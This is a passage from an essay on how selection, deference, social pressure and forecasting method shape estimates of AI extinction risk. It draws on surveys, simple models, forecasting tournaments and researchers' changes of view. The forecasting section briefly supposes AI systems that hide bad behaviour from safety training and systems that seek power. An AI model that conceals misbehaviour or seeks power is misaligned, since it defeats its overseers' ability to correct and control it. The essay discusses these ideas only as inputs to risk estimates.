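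Suppose the case for a claim has five steps, 80% of people would accept any given step, and people stop listening once they reject one. Of 1,000 people who start, about 410 hear the fifth step and 328 accept it. So 80% of those who heard the whole case believe it, although about two-thirds of those who started do not. Each sceptic also looks weak to believers when considered alone, because he or she rejected a step that most people accept. Believers can therefore feel very secure about a case that most people would reject if they heard all of it.

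This filter operates whether or not the claim is true. Raemon, a LessWrong user who replied to the post, had become more worried about AI over four years, partly from reading critics, who seemed to miss the main points. Noosphere89 agreed that bad objections are some evidence for a claim, but thought the filter limits how much anyone can learn from them. Raemon's method is sensible, but it depends on good critics choosing to write. In a LessWrong comment, Schubert points out that people who expect AI to matter less also take less part in the debate. Another user compared the filter to scam emails whose implausible stories put off careful readers early. A movement that makes some bad claims early may face fewer objections to its later claims, even if nobody planned this.

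### The same books and forums

People who join a group for different reasons may still grow more alike because they start reading the same things. In 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied the "epistemic culture" of AI safety, meaning the field's shared ways of producing knowledge and deciding what to believe. Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where they worked together, says that understanding this culture is crucial to evaluating the field's claims.

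Ahmed and her colleagues examined web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and follows forum debates about the future. She then takes a job building language models and keeps up with safety research on the same forums. She has read a great deal, but much of it may rest on the same few assumptions. Her high estimate of the risk could be a fair reading of that material, and a professor who had read different things could just as fairly arrive at a low one.

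Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* details how close the community is. Many prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writing with bringing them into the field. A small circle of donors funds much of the training of new researchers, and people join the Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong, by earning existing members' trust. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is one of these donors, so hostility from outside can't explain the criticism.

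Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. Someone who expects superhuman AI within a few years therefore has an honest, practical reason to post results on a forum instead. But that reason depends on their expectation, which slower outside review might have corrected.

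If a shared assumption is wrong, everyone who relies on it will be wrong in the same direction. Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks the AI safety field wrongly assumes that any sufficiently capable AI will resemble an animal, although no AI has evolved through a struggle to survive and reproduce. If he is right, a discussion among people who share this assumption would be unlikely to expose the mistake.

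The field is less uniform than this criticism may suggest. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports that 17 AI safety experts opposed the field's standard views more than their interviewers had expected. The leaders at the 2026 summit also gave very different estimates of the risk, though they had read much of the same material.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) responds to the worry about uniformity and reliance on trust by proposing a code of practice for the field that includes independent checks of safety claims. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations seriously but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. The sample was very small, Navaie judged the papers alone, and there was no comparison group, so such checks may be just as rare in other AI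 papers. Still, the result suggests that members often have to take one another's findings on trust.

### Trusting people who have been right

Trust can be a reasonable response to a good record. In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews attended an effective altruism conference and was dismayed that AI risk dominated the discussion. He warned in an article that speculating about a technology that did not exist might distract the movement from helping the poor. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) says he was plainly wrong. He now has much more trust in the people who predicted transformative AI. He cites two of them, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, whose forecasts for 2025 were very accurate except that they underestimated AI companies' revenue.

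Matthews now works for Coefficient Giving, so he has joined the community he once criticised. He gives a good reason for changing his mind, and anyone can check it, though the change could look like conformity. The community's record supports trusting its predictions about how fast AI will improve. It is much weaker evidence about the chance of extinction, on which, as Matthews notes, the people he met in 2015 disagreed with one another.

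Effective altruists have argued at length about how much to defer to Yudkowsky. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of other established researchers. Yudkowsky had thought about the subject longer than almost anyone, but he also had a history of dramatic and overconfident predictions. As a young man, he had expected nanotechnology to kill everyone within about a decade. Garfinkel also cited a post in which Yudkowsky treated humanity's early death as virtually certain. The post contained few arguments but drew a strong reaction, and Garfinkel inferred that people were responding to Yudkowsky's beliefs as well as his reasons. Garfinkel later conceded that he had picked his examples selectively and had not properly weighed them against Yudkowsky's expertise.

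One critic replied that anyone who proposes new ideas will have a mixed record, and that people with spotless records have mostly avoided big claims. On this view, deference helps people decide which ideas to take seriously, and matters less for settling exact probabilities. Garfinkel answered that the community already took AI risk seriously and now needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was 5% or 99%. The critic's argument is a good reason to read Yudkowsky, but a much weaker reason to adopt his probability estimate.

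People also defer to authorities outside the movement. *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that effective altruists who defer more to mainstream experts tend to give AI risk a lower priority. Deference can therefore raise or lower estimates of AI risk, depending on whom people trust.

### What a hundred agreeing members are worth

The critic also warned about people deferring to others who are themselves deferring. Someone's published estimate may already include their friends' opinions, and a reader who averages several such estimates will count the same opinion many times.

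A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose each of *n* members forms a private judgment, and the errors in these judgments are independent. Let *V* be the variance of each person's error, which is the average size of the error squared. Every member then blends their own judgment with that of the same admired thinker, whose error is independent of theirs and has the same variance. If they give the thinker a weight of *w*, then:

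error variance of the group's average = *w*²*V* + (1 − *w*)²*V*/*n*

The members' own errors tend to cancel out as the group grows, which is why the formula divides the second term by *n*. The thinker's error doesn't cancel because it is in everyone's estimate. With 100 members and a weight of one half, the variance is 0.25*V* + 0.0025*V*, or about *V*/4. The average of four people working independently would be about as accurate.

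| Weight each member gives the thinker | Independent judgments that 100 members are worth |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| One quarter | 15 |
| One half | 4 |
| Three quarters | 2 |

Adding members barely improves the group's judgment. A million people who each give half the weight to the same thinker's opinion provide about as much information as four independent judgments. The group also looks more certain than it should, because blending in the same opinion halves the spread of its members' estimates.

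Yet each member was right to defer, because deferring made their own estimate more accurate. With a weight of one half on the admired thinker's view, the variance of a member's error falls from *V* to *V*/2, even though the group's average becomes much less accurate. A book that everyone has read can have the same effect as such a thinker.

A member who counts her colleagues' opinions as independent evidence, when they are not, will give an outsider's argument too little weight. This is a statistical mistake, and she can make it without trying to protect her identity. A sceptic whose colleagues all trust the same famous sceptic can make it too. The mistake could help explain why arguments between the camps change so little.

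### Estimates before and after joining

Whether a group's unusual view deserves trust depends partly on where it came from. In *Ingroup deference*, Trammell illustrates this with a population made up half of sceptics, who initially give some claim a probability of 1/3, and half of enthusiasts, who initially give it 1/2. One woman does research that has an 80% chance of revealing nothing, a 10% chance of justifying an increase of 1/6 and a 10% chance of justifying an equal decrease. Afterwards, she puts the probability at 1/2.

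Someone with a high estimate may be a sceptic who learned something or an enthusiast who learned nothing. To a stranger, the second is eight times as likely, so the stranger should raise his own estimate by only a ninth of 1/6, about 2 percentage points. A friend who knows that the person began as a sceptic should raise his by the full 1/6, about 17 points. Trammell concludes that people who know a community well should move towards its unusual beliefs if the community started with ordinary ones and changed through learning, and away from them if it held the unusual beliefs from the start.

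The same information would help to separate fair reasoning from bias. Researchers would need people's estimates from before they joined, while they were members and after they left, along with estimates from people who read the same material and never joined. Each explanation predicts a somewhat different pattern:

| Explanation | Before joining | As a member | Around leaving | Readers who never join |
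|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Already high | Changes little | Falls before the person leaves | Stay low, since the material did not convince them |
| Shared evidence | Like outsiders' | Rises with reading | Mostly stays up | Rise about as much as members |
| Reasonable trust | Like outsiders' | Moves towards members with good records | Stays up unless those members prove wrong | Rise if they know those records |
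| Identity protection | Like outsiders' | Rises, then resists contrary evidence | Falls afterwards, without new evidence | Rise less than members |

Readers who never join are the least helpful group for distinguishing sorting from identity protection, because both predict that their estimates of AI risk will stay lower than members'. It is more informative to look at when people who leave change their estimates. If a woman's estimate falls only after she leaves, and no new argument explains the drop, her membership was probably keeping it high, though the influence of new friends could also explain the drop.

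Surveys of effective altruists provide part of this comparison, though they measure which causes people prioritize, not how likely people think catastrophe is. *Have EA Priorities Changed Over Time?* compared people who joined in different years and also tracked people who answered in both 2015 and 2017. Tracking the same people is the better method, since a difference between cohorts may only mean that the movement has begun to attract different people.

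In 2019, 42% of respondents said they had changed their main cause since joining the movement, according to Rethink Priorities' *EAS2019 Cause Prioritization*. Of these, 54% had moved towards protecting the long-term future or preventing catastrophes. That is about 23% of all respondents, so people who already held these views when they joined can't account for all of the agreement. But those who changed could have been persuaded by arguments, by trusted friends or by a wish to fit in. The figures would also leave out any members who left because they disliked the movement's new direction.

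Field's survey of AI experts provides some evidence about people who encounter the material without joining the community. Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four short passages, three warnings about advanced technology and one ordinary news article about AI. Their concern rose slightly, but not distinguishably from chance, and the warnings had much the same effect as the news article. This result counts somewhat against Field's suggestion that sceptics are mostly unfamiliar with the arguments. However, the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued past it, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of years of forum debates.

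*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The organisers surveyed the audience before and after the event and could match the answers of 89 people. Among these people, the median estimate afterwards was a 70% chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment. People who choose to attend an event about a book with that title are unlikely to be typical, so sorting may account for much of the 70% figure.

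Training programmes offer a better opportunity. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, which pairs new safety researchers with mentors, have grown about twentyfold in three years, and that the programme is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Researchers could ask all applicants for their estimates of AI risk, ask again a year or two later, and compare those who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out. Both groups would have started with similar interests, so sorting could not easily explain a gap that opened afterwards. The programme could also give the rejected applicants the same reading list, to separate the effect of membership from that of the course material.

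## The social cost of changing one's mind

If the estimates of applicants MATS accepted did diverge from those of applicants it narrowly turned down, researchers would know that joining the field changes people's estimates, but not why. One possible reason is that members who disagree with their colleagues can lose friends, invitations or a job.

### Why conforming can pay

One voter's opinion has no effect on the climate, so Kahan thinks a voter can sensibly put her standing among her friends first. In a 2014 lecture on the Cultural Cognition Project's website, he called the result of everyone doing this the "tragedy of the science communications commons". The name alludes to herders who share a pasture. Each gains by adding another animal, and together they ruin the grass. Similarly, people who each protect their own standing make it harder for their society to agree on what the evidence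 shows. People who understand this still have no reason to stop, because correcting one person's opinion would change nothing.

In *Debunking Creedal Beliefs*, the philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi gives three conditions under which people are likely to believe what suits their group. Being wrong has to do the individual almost no harm, other people have to care what the individual believes, and the evidence has to be too complicated to check easily. Friends can't easily talk someone into jumping off a bridge, because being wrong could kill that person. Even a billion dollars would not get most people to believe that 2 + 2 = 5, because the answer is easy to check.

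It is very hard to check whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. How much a person's answer matters to the people around them depends on who those people are. Few voters would lose a friend over it, but someone at an AI safety organisation works with people who have built their careers around the question.

The first condition is more doubtful. Kahan was describing ordinary citizens, whereas a company's chief scientist can delay a model and an official can draft a rule. Suppose a correct view would let a safety researcher cut the chance of human extinction by one in a million. Her own chance of survival would barely change, so if she were selfish she would still do better to keep her colleagues happy. But across eight billion people, the reduction would save 8,000 lives on average, which gives her a strong reason to get the answer right if she cares about strangers.

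This objection probably weakens the pressure on specialists, many of whom chose the work because they care about strangers. But the 8,000 lives are distant and uncertain, unlike the lost friendship. Joshi also thinks social incentives bias people's reasoning without their noticing, in which case good intentions offer limited protection.

People with influence can also have more to lose. Kahan told The Narwhal, a Canadian news site, that if he marched around Yale with a sign calling climate change a hoax, his life would get worse even though he has tenure. His other example was Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman with very high ratings from conservative groups, who voiced concern about climate change and soon afterwards lost his party's primary. Inglis had also voted for the 2008 bank bailout, which angered many conservatives, so climate was probably not the only reason he lost.

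### Hiding a belief and losing it

Someone under this kind of pressure can keep her belief and hide it. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for misstating what one wants because of social pressure, and people can misstate their beliefs for the same reason. Alternatively, she can come to believe what it benefits her to say.

Joshi gives two reasons why belief tends to follow speech, as in the second option, even though colleagues can only react to what they see and hear. People are fairly good at telling whether someone means what they say, and it is uncomfortable to think one thing, say another and keep track of who is listening. The philosopher Daniel Williams argues similarly in *Socially adaptive belief* that people form some beliefs according to unconscious expectations of how others will react. In Cardiff University's *The Social Roots of Irrationality*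 (2022), he adds that nobody feels this happening, because everyone has a comforting sense of their own objectivity.

Joshi's point about detection seems weaker for AI risk than for religion or party politics. A congregation may notice that a member has lost his faith, but nobody can tell from a researcher's manner whether she puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% or 10%. People in this debate who want to fit in may therefore misreport their views more often than they change them.

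### A model of what people report

A simple model illustrates how misreporting could work. Let *b* be a researcher's private estimate of the risk, *g* the group's norm (the estimate her colleagues consider sensible) and *r* the figure she gives in public. She dislikes being insincere and dislikes standing out, and each discomfort grows with the square of the distance involved. She therefore picks the *r* that minimises

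*a*(*r* − *b*)² + *c*(*r* − *g*)²

where *a* is how much she minds being insincere and *c* is how much she minds standing out. The minimum is where the derivative, 2*a*(*r* − *b*) + 2*c*(*r* − *g*), equals zero, which gives

*r* = (*ab* + *cg*) / (*a* + *c*)

Her public figure is a weighted average of her own view and the group's. The table shows some results when she minds standing out twice as much as being insincere (*a* = 1, *c* = 2):

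| Situation | Private estimate | Group's norm | Public estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worried researcher among sceptics | 10% | 1% | 4% |
| New evidence raises her private estimate | 22% | 1% | 8% |
| The norm rises instead | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| A sceptic among worried colleagues | 1% | 25% | 17% |

The researcher's public estimate shows only a third of any change in her private estimate, so when new evidence raises her private estimate by 12 points, her colleagues hear a rise of 4. When the norm moves first, her public estimate rises by 6 points although she has learned nothing. An observer would think she had just changed her mind, but she had only stopped understating her view.

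A norm can also collapse without outside pressure. Suppose everyone in a group privately puts the risk at 10% but thinks the acceptable answer is 1%, so they all say 4%. If they then treat 4% as the norm, they will say 6% the next time, then 7.3%, and gradually approach 10%. This happens only if members take the norm from one another. If they take it from a funder or an admired founder who still says 1%, they could go on saying 4% indefinitely.

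The outcome is very different if people come to believe what they say. Suppose the norm stays at 1%, and each year the researcher sincerely adopts the figure she gave in public the year before. Her private estimate falls from 10% to 4%, then 2%, then 1.3%. If the norm rises after that, she no longer has a much higher private estimate to reveal.

Nobody has measured *a* or *c* for people who work on AI, but the same weights give a rough idea of how much the 2023 study could have missed. The worried group's median fell by 5 percentage points and the sceptics' rose by 0.02. If participants reported only a third of their real change, the worried group's median would have fallen by 15 points and the sceptics' would have risen by only 0.06. Misreporting would have to be far stronger than this to hide a real change of mind among the sceptics.

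### Bengio and Hinton

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023), Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose research helped lead to modern AI, described his own resistance to the idea that AI is dangerous. He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book about losing control of AI, and understood the argument, but he went on feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way". When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, he first looked for its failures, but within a couple of months it had impressed him. He later cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years. He found the change painful because it meant asking whether his life's work had done harm, and he thinks most people would rather find a reassuring argument than face that question.

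This sounds like a confession of motivated reasoning, but Bengio also had a respectable reason for his earlier view. The systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that it was hard to imagine them as a threat, and he changed his mind after much better ones appeared. He also describes a threat to his good opinion of himself more than to his standing with colleagues. Williams thinks psychologists have overrated private comforts, such as thinking well of oneself, as a cause of irrational belief and underrated social incentives. Bengio's account fits the psychologists' older explanation better, although a scientist's opinion of himself surely depends partly on what other scientists think of him.

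His explanations of the change have varied in emphasis. In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said he had not taken the safety arguments seriously until he thought about the future of his children and grandchild, and that he was moved by "love, not fear". His 2023 essay also mentions the grandchild, so the accounts do not conflict, but they give different weight to technical surprise and family. If Joshi and Williams are right, nobody can settle by introspection which mattered more, because biased people see only good reasons for their own beliefs.

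People can describe their own silence more reliably than others can. According to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of the field, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. He no longer thought general AI was decades away, and he put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% to 20%. In the model's terms, his private estimate had already changed, and leaving Google made it easier to report. He was 75 and famous, so he could give up a job that a younger researcher would need.

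### A resignation from Anthropic

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but felt they had to win the race because any rival would be less careful. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

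Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before any would have vested (become his to keep). He still owned OpenAI shares and did not say how much the Anthropic shares were worth. Giving up money is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong about AI. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety but feared what competition would lead it to do later.

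Coxon seems mainly to have changed what he was willing to say and do about AI risk, which he had known of for years, and he may not have changed his mind much. He came across Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* while still at school, according to *Who is Jacob Coxon* (2026), and a former colleague described him as a normal researcher who understood the risks about as well as his peers did.

Gizmodo's *The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All* quotes him as saying that executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press, but that he hears the same people express fear privately. If so, their public statements understate their worry, as the model would predict for worried people facing a sceptical audience. But this is one man's report of private conversations, and he wanted the public to take the danger more seriously.

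Some of his colleagues then spoke up without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) stresses that he said this under his own name while still in his job, and that many serious researchers put the risk far lower. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If Marks is right, high estimates are normal at Anthropic, and Hubinger needed less courage to give one than a professor in a sceptical department would.

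Hubinger and Coxon agree that the danger from AI is real but disagree about whether to keep working at a company that is building it. Staff at such a company may therefore lose very little by giving a high estimate of the risk, but a great deal by concluding that they should leave. Surveys that record only probability estimates would not measure this pressure.

Earlier warnings attracted far less attention than Coxon's. Lichtenberg cites 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's 2024 post on leaving OpenAI, which made a very similar complaint, and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's February 2026 post on leaving Anthropic. Sharma wrote that the world was "in peril" but, as Landymore noted in *Doom and Gloom*, gave almost no specifics. Within about two days of Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell".

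Public opinion had meanwhile turned against data centres, which Lichtenberg thinks prepared people to listen. He also describes what Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it themselves. A politician who spoke up that week might have been revealing an old worry now that it was safe, or adopting a new one because others were voicing it. An observer could not easily tell which, and either could happen whether or not the warning was true.

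### Jobs, shares and grants

Nolan reported in September 2026 that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion. Employees who own shares have a financial reason to hope that nobody halts development. They have less reason to believe that AI is harmless, since a technology that could overpower humanity also sounds profitable. The most comfortable belief for a shareholder may be that AI is very dangerous and that their own company is the right one to build it.

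Companies can also penalise dissent financially. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit papers required departing staff to promise not to criticise the company, and allowed it to cancel the vested shares of those who refused. It dropped these terms after Vox reported them. Anthropic appears to want staff who care less about money. An earlier Axios *Scoop* (2026) described job candidates being asked how they would feel if its stock went to zero. One wrote on Blind, an anonymous site for employees, that he had admitted he would be unhappy and that the interviewer seemed to dislike the answer. The question may select people who would give up their shares on principle, but candidates also learn from it which answer the company prefers.

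AI safety funding comes from a few donors, and someone in the field who decided that the risk was negligible would lose the reason for her job as well as the grant that pays for it. She might earn more at an AI company, since these companies hire people with similar training, but she would probably leave behind many of her friends. A machine-learning professor who became alarmed about AI risk would usually keep his post and salary. But he might lose some colleagues' respect, or feel obliged to change direction after decades of research, as Bengio did when he decided to spend the rest of his life trying to reduce the risks.

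It is less clear whether safety funders punish dissent. Some critics within effective altruism have said that people with influence over junior researchers' grants and jobs discouraged criticism because they assumed that Open Philanthropy might withdraw money, but this does not show that it would have. Other members doubt that critics suffer much, and suspect that every anonymous complaint makes criticism look more dangerous, which leads to more anonymity. Expecting a penalty can keep people quiet as effectively as facing one, even if the penalty does not exist. However, Transformer published its attack on the field's insularity while its main funder was the field's largest donor.

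### Communities that praise a change of mind

Rationalists and effective altruists can reply that their communities admire people who change their minds. A member who publicly admits she was wrong and explains why can expect praise. Superforecasters have a professional reason to revise their estimates, because tournaments score them on accuracy. If the reward for updating is larger than the penalty for leaving the group's position, people no longer gain by conforming.

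The history of both movements gives this reply some support, since their leading members came to worry about AI only after years of thinking otherwise. But in most of the best-known cases, the person ended up agreeing with the community. Karnofsky and Matthews, for example, both started as critics and later adopted its concern about AI. A community that rewarded only converts would have produced the same stories. It would be more telling to know whether colleagues still invite a respected safety researcher to speak, and recommend her for jobs, after she lowers her estimate of the risk from 30% to 1%.

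Such cases may exist without becoming famous. Coxon went from obscurity to prominence "literally overnight", as Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* put it, because the press is more interested in a man who quits an AI company to warn of extinction than in a woman who quietly stops worrying and takes a job in medical software. People who stayed silent to keep their shares leave no public account either, so the published stories overrepresent people who became alarmed and underrepresent those whose losses were too painful to discuss.

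## Outside-view forecasters and inside-view experts

Superforecasters and AI safety researchers differ in both the probabilities they reach and the methods they use. Superforecasters usually start with the outside view, forecasting from the record of similar cases, while many researchers prefer the inside view, forecasting from a causal account of the case at hand. Honest people who use different methods can reach very different conclusions from the same facts. But people can also acquire a methodological identity, a sense of who they are based on how they reason rather than what they conclude, which gives them a reason to protect their method.

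### Two routes to an estimate

Suppose Carla and David both want to estimate the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Carla takes the outside view. She looks for a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble this one, and works out the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in those cases. Then she adjusts the rate for the ways AI differs from them.

In 1993 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo wrote that, given equal skill, the outside view is "much more likely to yield a realistic estimate". Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, quotes them and collects reference classes for superhuman AI. His averages depend enormously on the class:

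| Reference class | Average chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Other threats to humanity, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | 0.005% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% |
| Species that met a much more intelligent one | 6.7% |

Carla chooses inventions. None has wiped out humanity, but a base rate of zero would imply that none ever could. Freitas-Groff avoids this with a standard correction, which adds one imaginary case to the record and counts it as half an extinction. After *n* threatening inventions without an extinction, the estimate for the next one is

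0.5 / (*n* + 1)

Carla counts 20 such inventions, which gives 0.5/21, or 2.4%. She thinks there is an 80% chance that anyone builds superhuman AI by 2100, so the figure falls to 1.9%. Finally, she halves it to about 1% because some people live in very remote places and would be hard to kill.

David takes the inside view and breaks the story into steps. He borrows a chain from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, most of which Hadshar sets out. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

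| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI that plans and acts strategically | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| The damage grows into an existential catastrophe | 37% | 5% |

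Carlsmith's published total is 5%, and the last probability is inferred from it. His total covers catastrophes by 2070, including a permanent loss of human control. David estimates about a 3% chance of extinction by 2100. He raises the probability of the first step to 80% to allow for thirty more years, and assumes that half of these catastrophes would kill everyone.

Now suppose researchers find that safety training mostly teaches models to hide bad behaviour. David raises the third step from 40% to 60%, and his estimate climbs to 4.6%. Carla's record of inventions hasn't changed, so she stays at 1%. Then a historian finds 20 more inventions that frightened well-informed people and did no such harm. Carla's base rate drops to 0.5/41, and her estimate falls to 0.5%. David's chain has no step about past inventions, so he stays at 4.6%. The gap between their estimates has grown from threefold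 to ninefold, though neither wanted a particular answer. Both made the mistake of ignoring relevant evidence, but people can make that mistake without any loyalty to a group.

Some information changes the forecasts of both groups. After the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The superforecasters' median rose by a larger factor, but the experts' was still six times as high. Most of the disagreement was about what advanced AI would do rather than whether it would arrive.

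Both methods leave room for a person's motives to affect the estimate. If David raised every probability in Carlsmith's chain by a fifth, the total would rise from 5% to about 12%, and if he lowered each by a fifth, it would fall below 2%. No single change would look unreasonable. Carla has even more freedom, because the highest average in Freitas-Groff's table is over 1,200 times the lowest. Critics call the resulting argument "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps proposing the class it prefers. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that it helps to know which class a person needs for a high or low answer. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes the more basic objection that no reference class exists for this risk. That doesn't seem to justify ignoring history, but it is a good reason to distrust a precise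 figure based on it.

### When a method becomes an identity

Superforecasters earn their title through results. Tournament organisers usually grade forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a person gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it doesn't. According to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), superforecasters are about 1.5% of a self-selected pool of participants. Good Judgment, the company that sells their forecasts, now considers only people who have forecast on at least 100 questions on its public site, according to its chief executive (Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*).

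Training and teamwork matter too. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and his co-author Dan Gardner report that a tutorial of about an hour, on matters such as base rates and common biases, made ordinary volunteers more accurate. They describe the superforecasters' ethos as treating beliefs as hypotheses to be tested rather than treasures to be guarded. People who live up to this should be unusually hard to bias, since their pride depends on changing their minds. There is some evidence that the practice helps. Tetlock and two colleagues found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation, according to Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*

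Forecasters can be willing to revise any particular belief and still be defensive about their method. Superforecasters are also a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, as Hadshar notes. Nobody could score a forecast for 2100, so the organisers of the 2022 tournament gave participants points for predicting one another's answers. Superforecasters did this better than experts, mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The best fifth of superforecasters at this task put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters overall. They may have had better judgment, or their views may have been more typical of the group.

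Experts also take pride in understanding how the technology works. Someone who has spent ten years studying how training shapes a model's goals may see a forecaster who starts from the history of inventions as a person who hasn't learned the subject. Yudkowsky has complained that people use the phrase "outside view" to end conversations. The complaint is fair when someone refuses to discuss the mechanism, but it also gives experts an easy way to dismiss base rates that don't suit them.

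A person's forecasting method is enough to predict which facts about AI will change their mind. If the method is also part of their identity, we can also predict that they will resist facts that discredit it. Suppose base rates had a poor record on AI questions. Forecasters who treat base rates as a tool would count that record as another base rate and trust the tool less on AI. But forecasters whose standing depends on base rates would search the record for flaws they would overlook in a good one. Similarly, an expert who identifies with their method would be hard to persuade that a simple trend line forecasts better than their causal model.

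### The record on AI

The 2022 tournament provides the most direct comparison. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the 38 of its 172 questions that the organisers had scored by September 2025, but they were not equally wrong about AI. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*:

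| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Each result was two to four times as probable on the experts' forecasts. The four questions weren't independent, though, because they all depended on how fast language models improved. If they had been independent, the four ratios could be multiplied to give about 65, which would be overwhelming evidence for the experts' view of AI progress. The actual evidence is much weaker, and perhaps not much stronger than a single question would provide.

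The superforecasters' caution helped them elsewhere. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, but experts did so by more. Experts' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, and superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. A habit of expecting slow change is enough to explain this pattern, without any concern for standing.

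Individual forecasters, whether they took the outside view or were inside-view experts, failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Accuracy on the 38 questions also did not correlate with participants' views of long-term risk. The tournament's AI results therefore do not support an expert's high estimate of extinction risk.

Repeated mistakes are better evidence of attachment than a single one. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt began running contests to predict AI test scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin and continued to do so in the second year, when machine-learning researchers had improved. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports nearly the opposite, that experts underestimated progress even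 more than forecasters did. It also discusses a separate survey of AI researchers, so the two accounts may refer to different experts. Neither can establish that superforecasters resisted the first year's results rather than adjusting their forecasts too slowly.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Technical knowledge did not guarantee accurate forecasts. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median predicted date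 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054, but OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

Todd had argued in early 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so he was not a neutral judge, though he scored his own forecasts too. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. Publishing that miss was admirable, but it did him little harm, because people who worry about AI won't think less of someone for having worried too little. Superforecasters who admit the same mistake have to admit that their method failed. But Todd also found that most forecasters had rightly expected no large effect on GDP or employment so far, which gives some support to betting on continuity.

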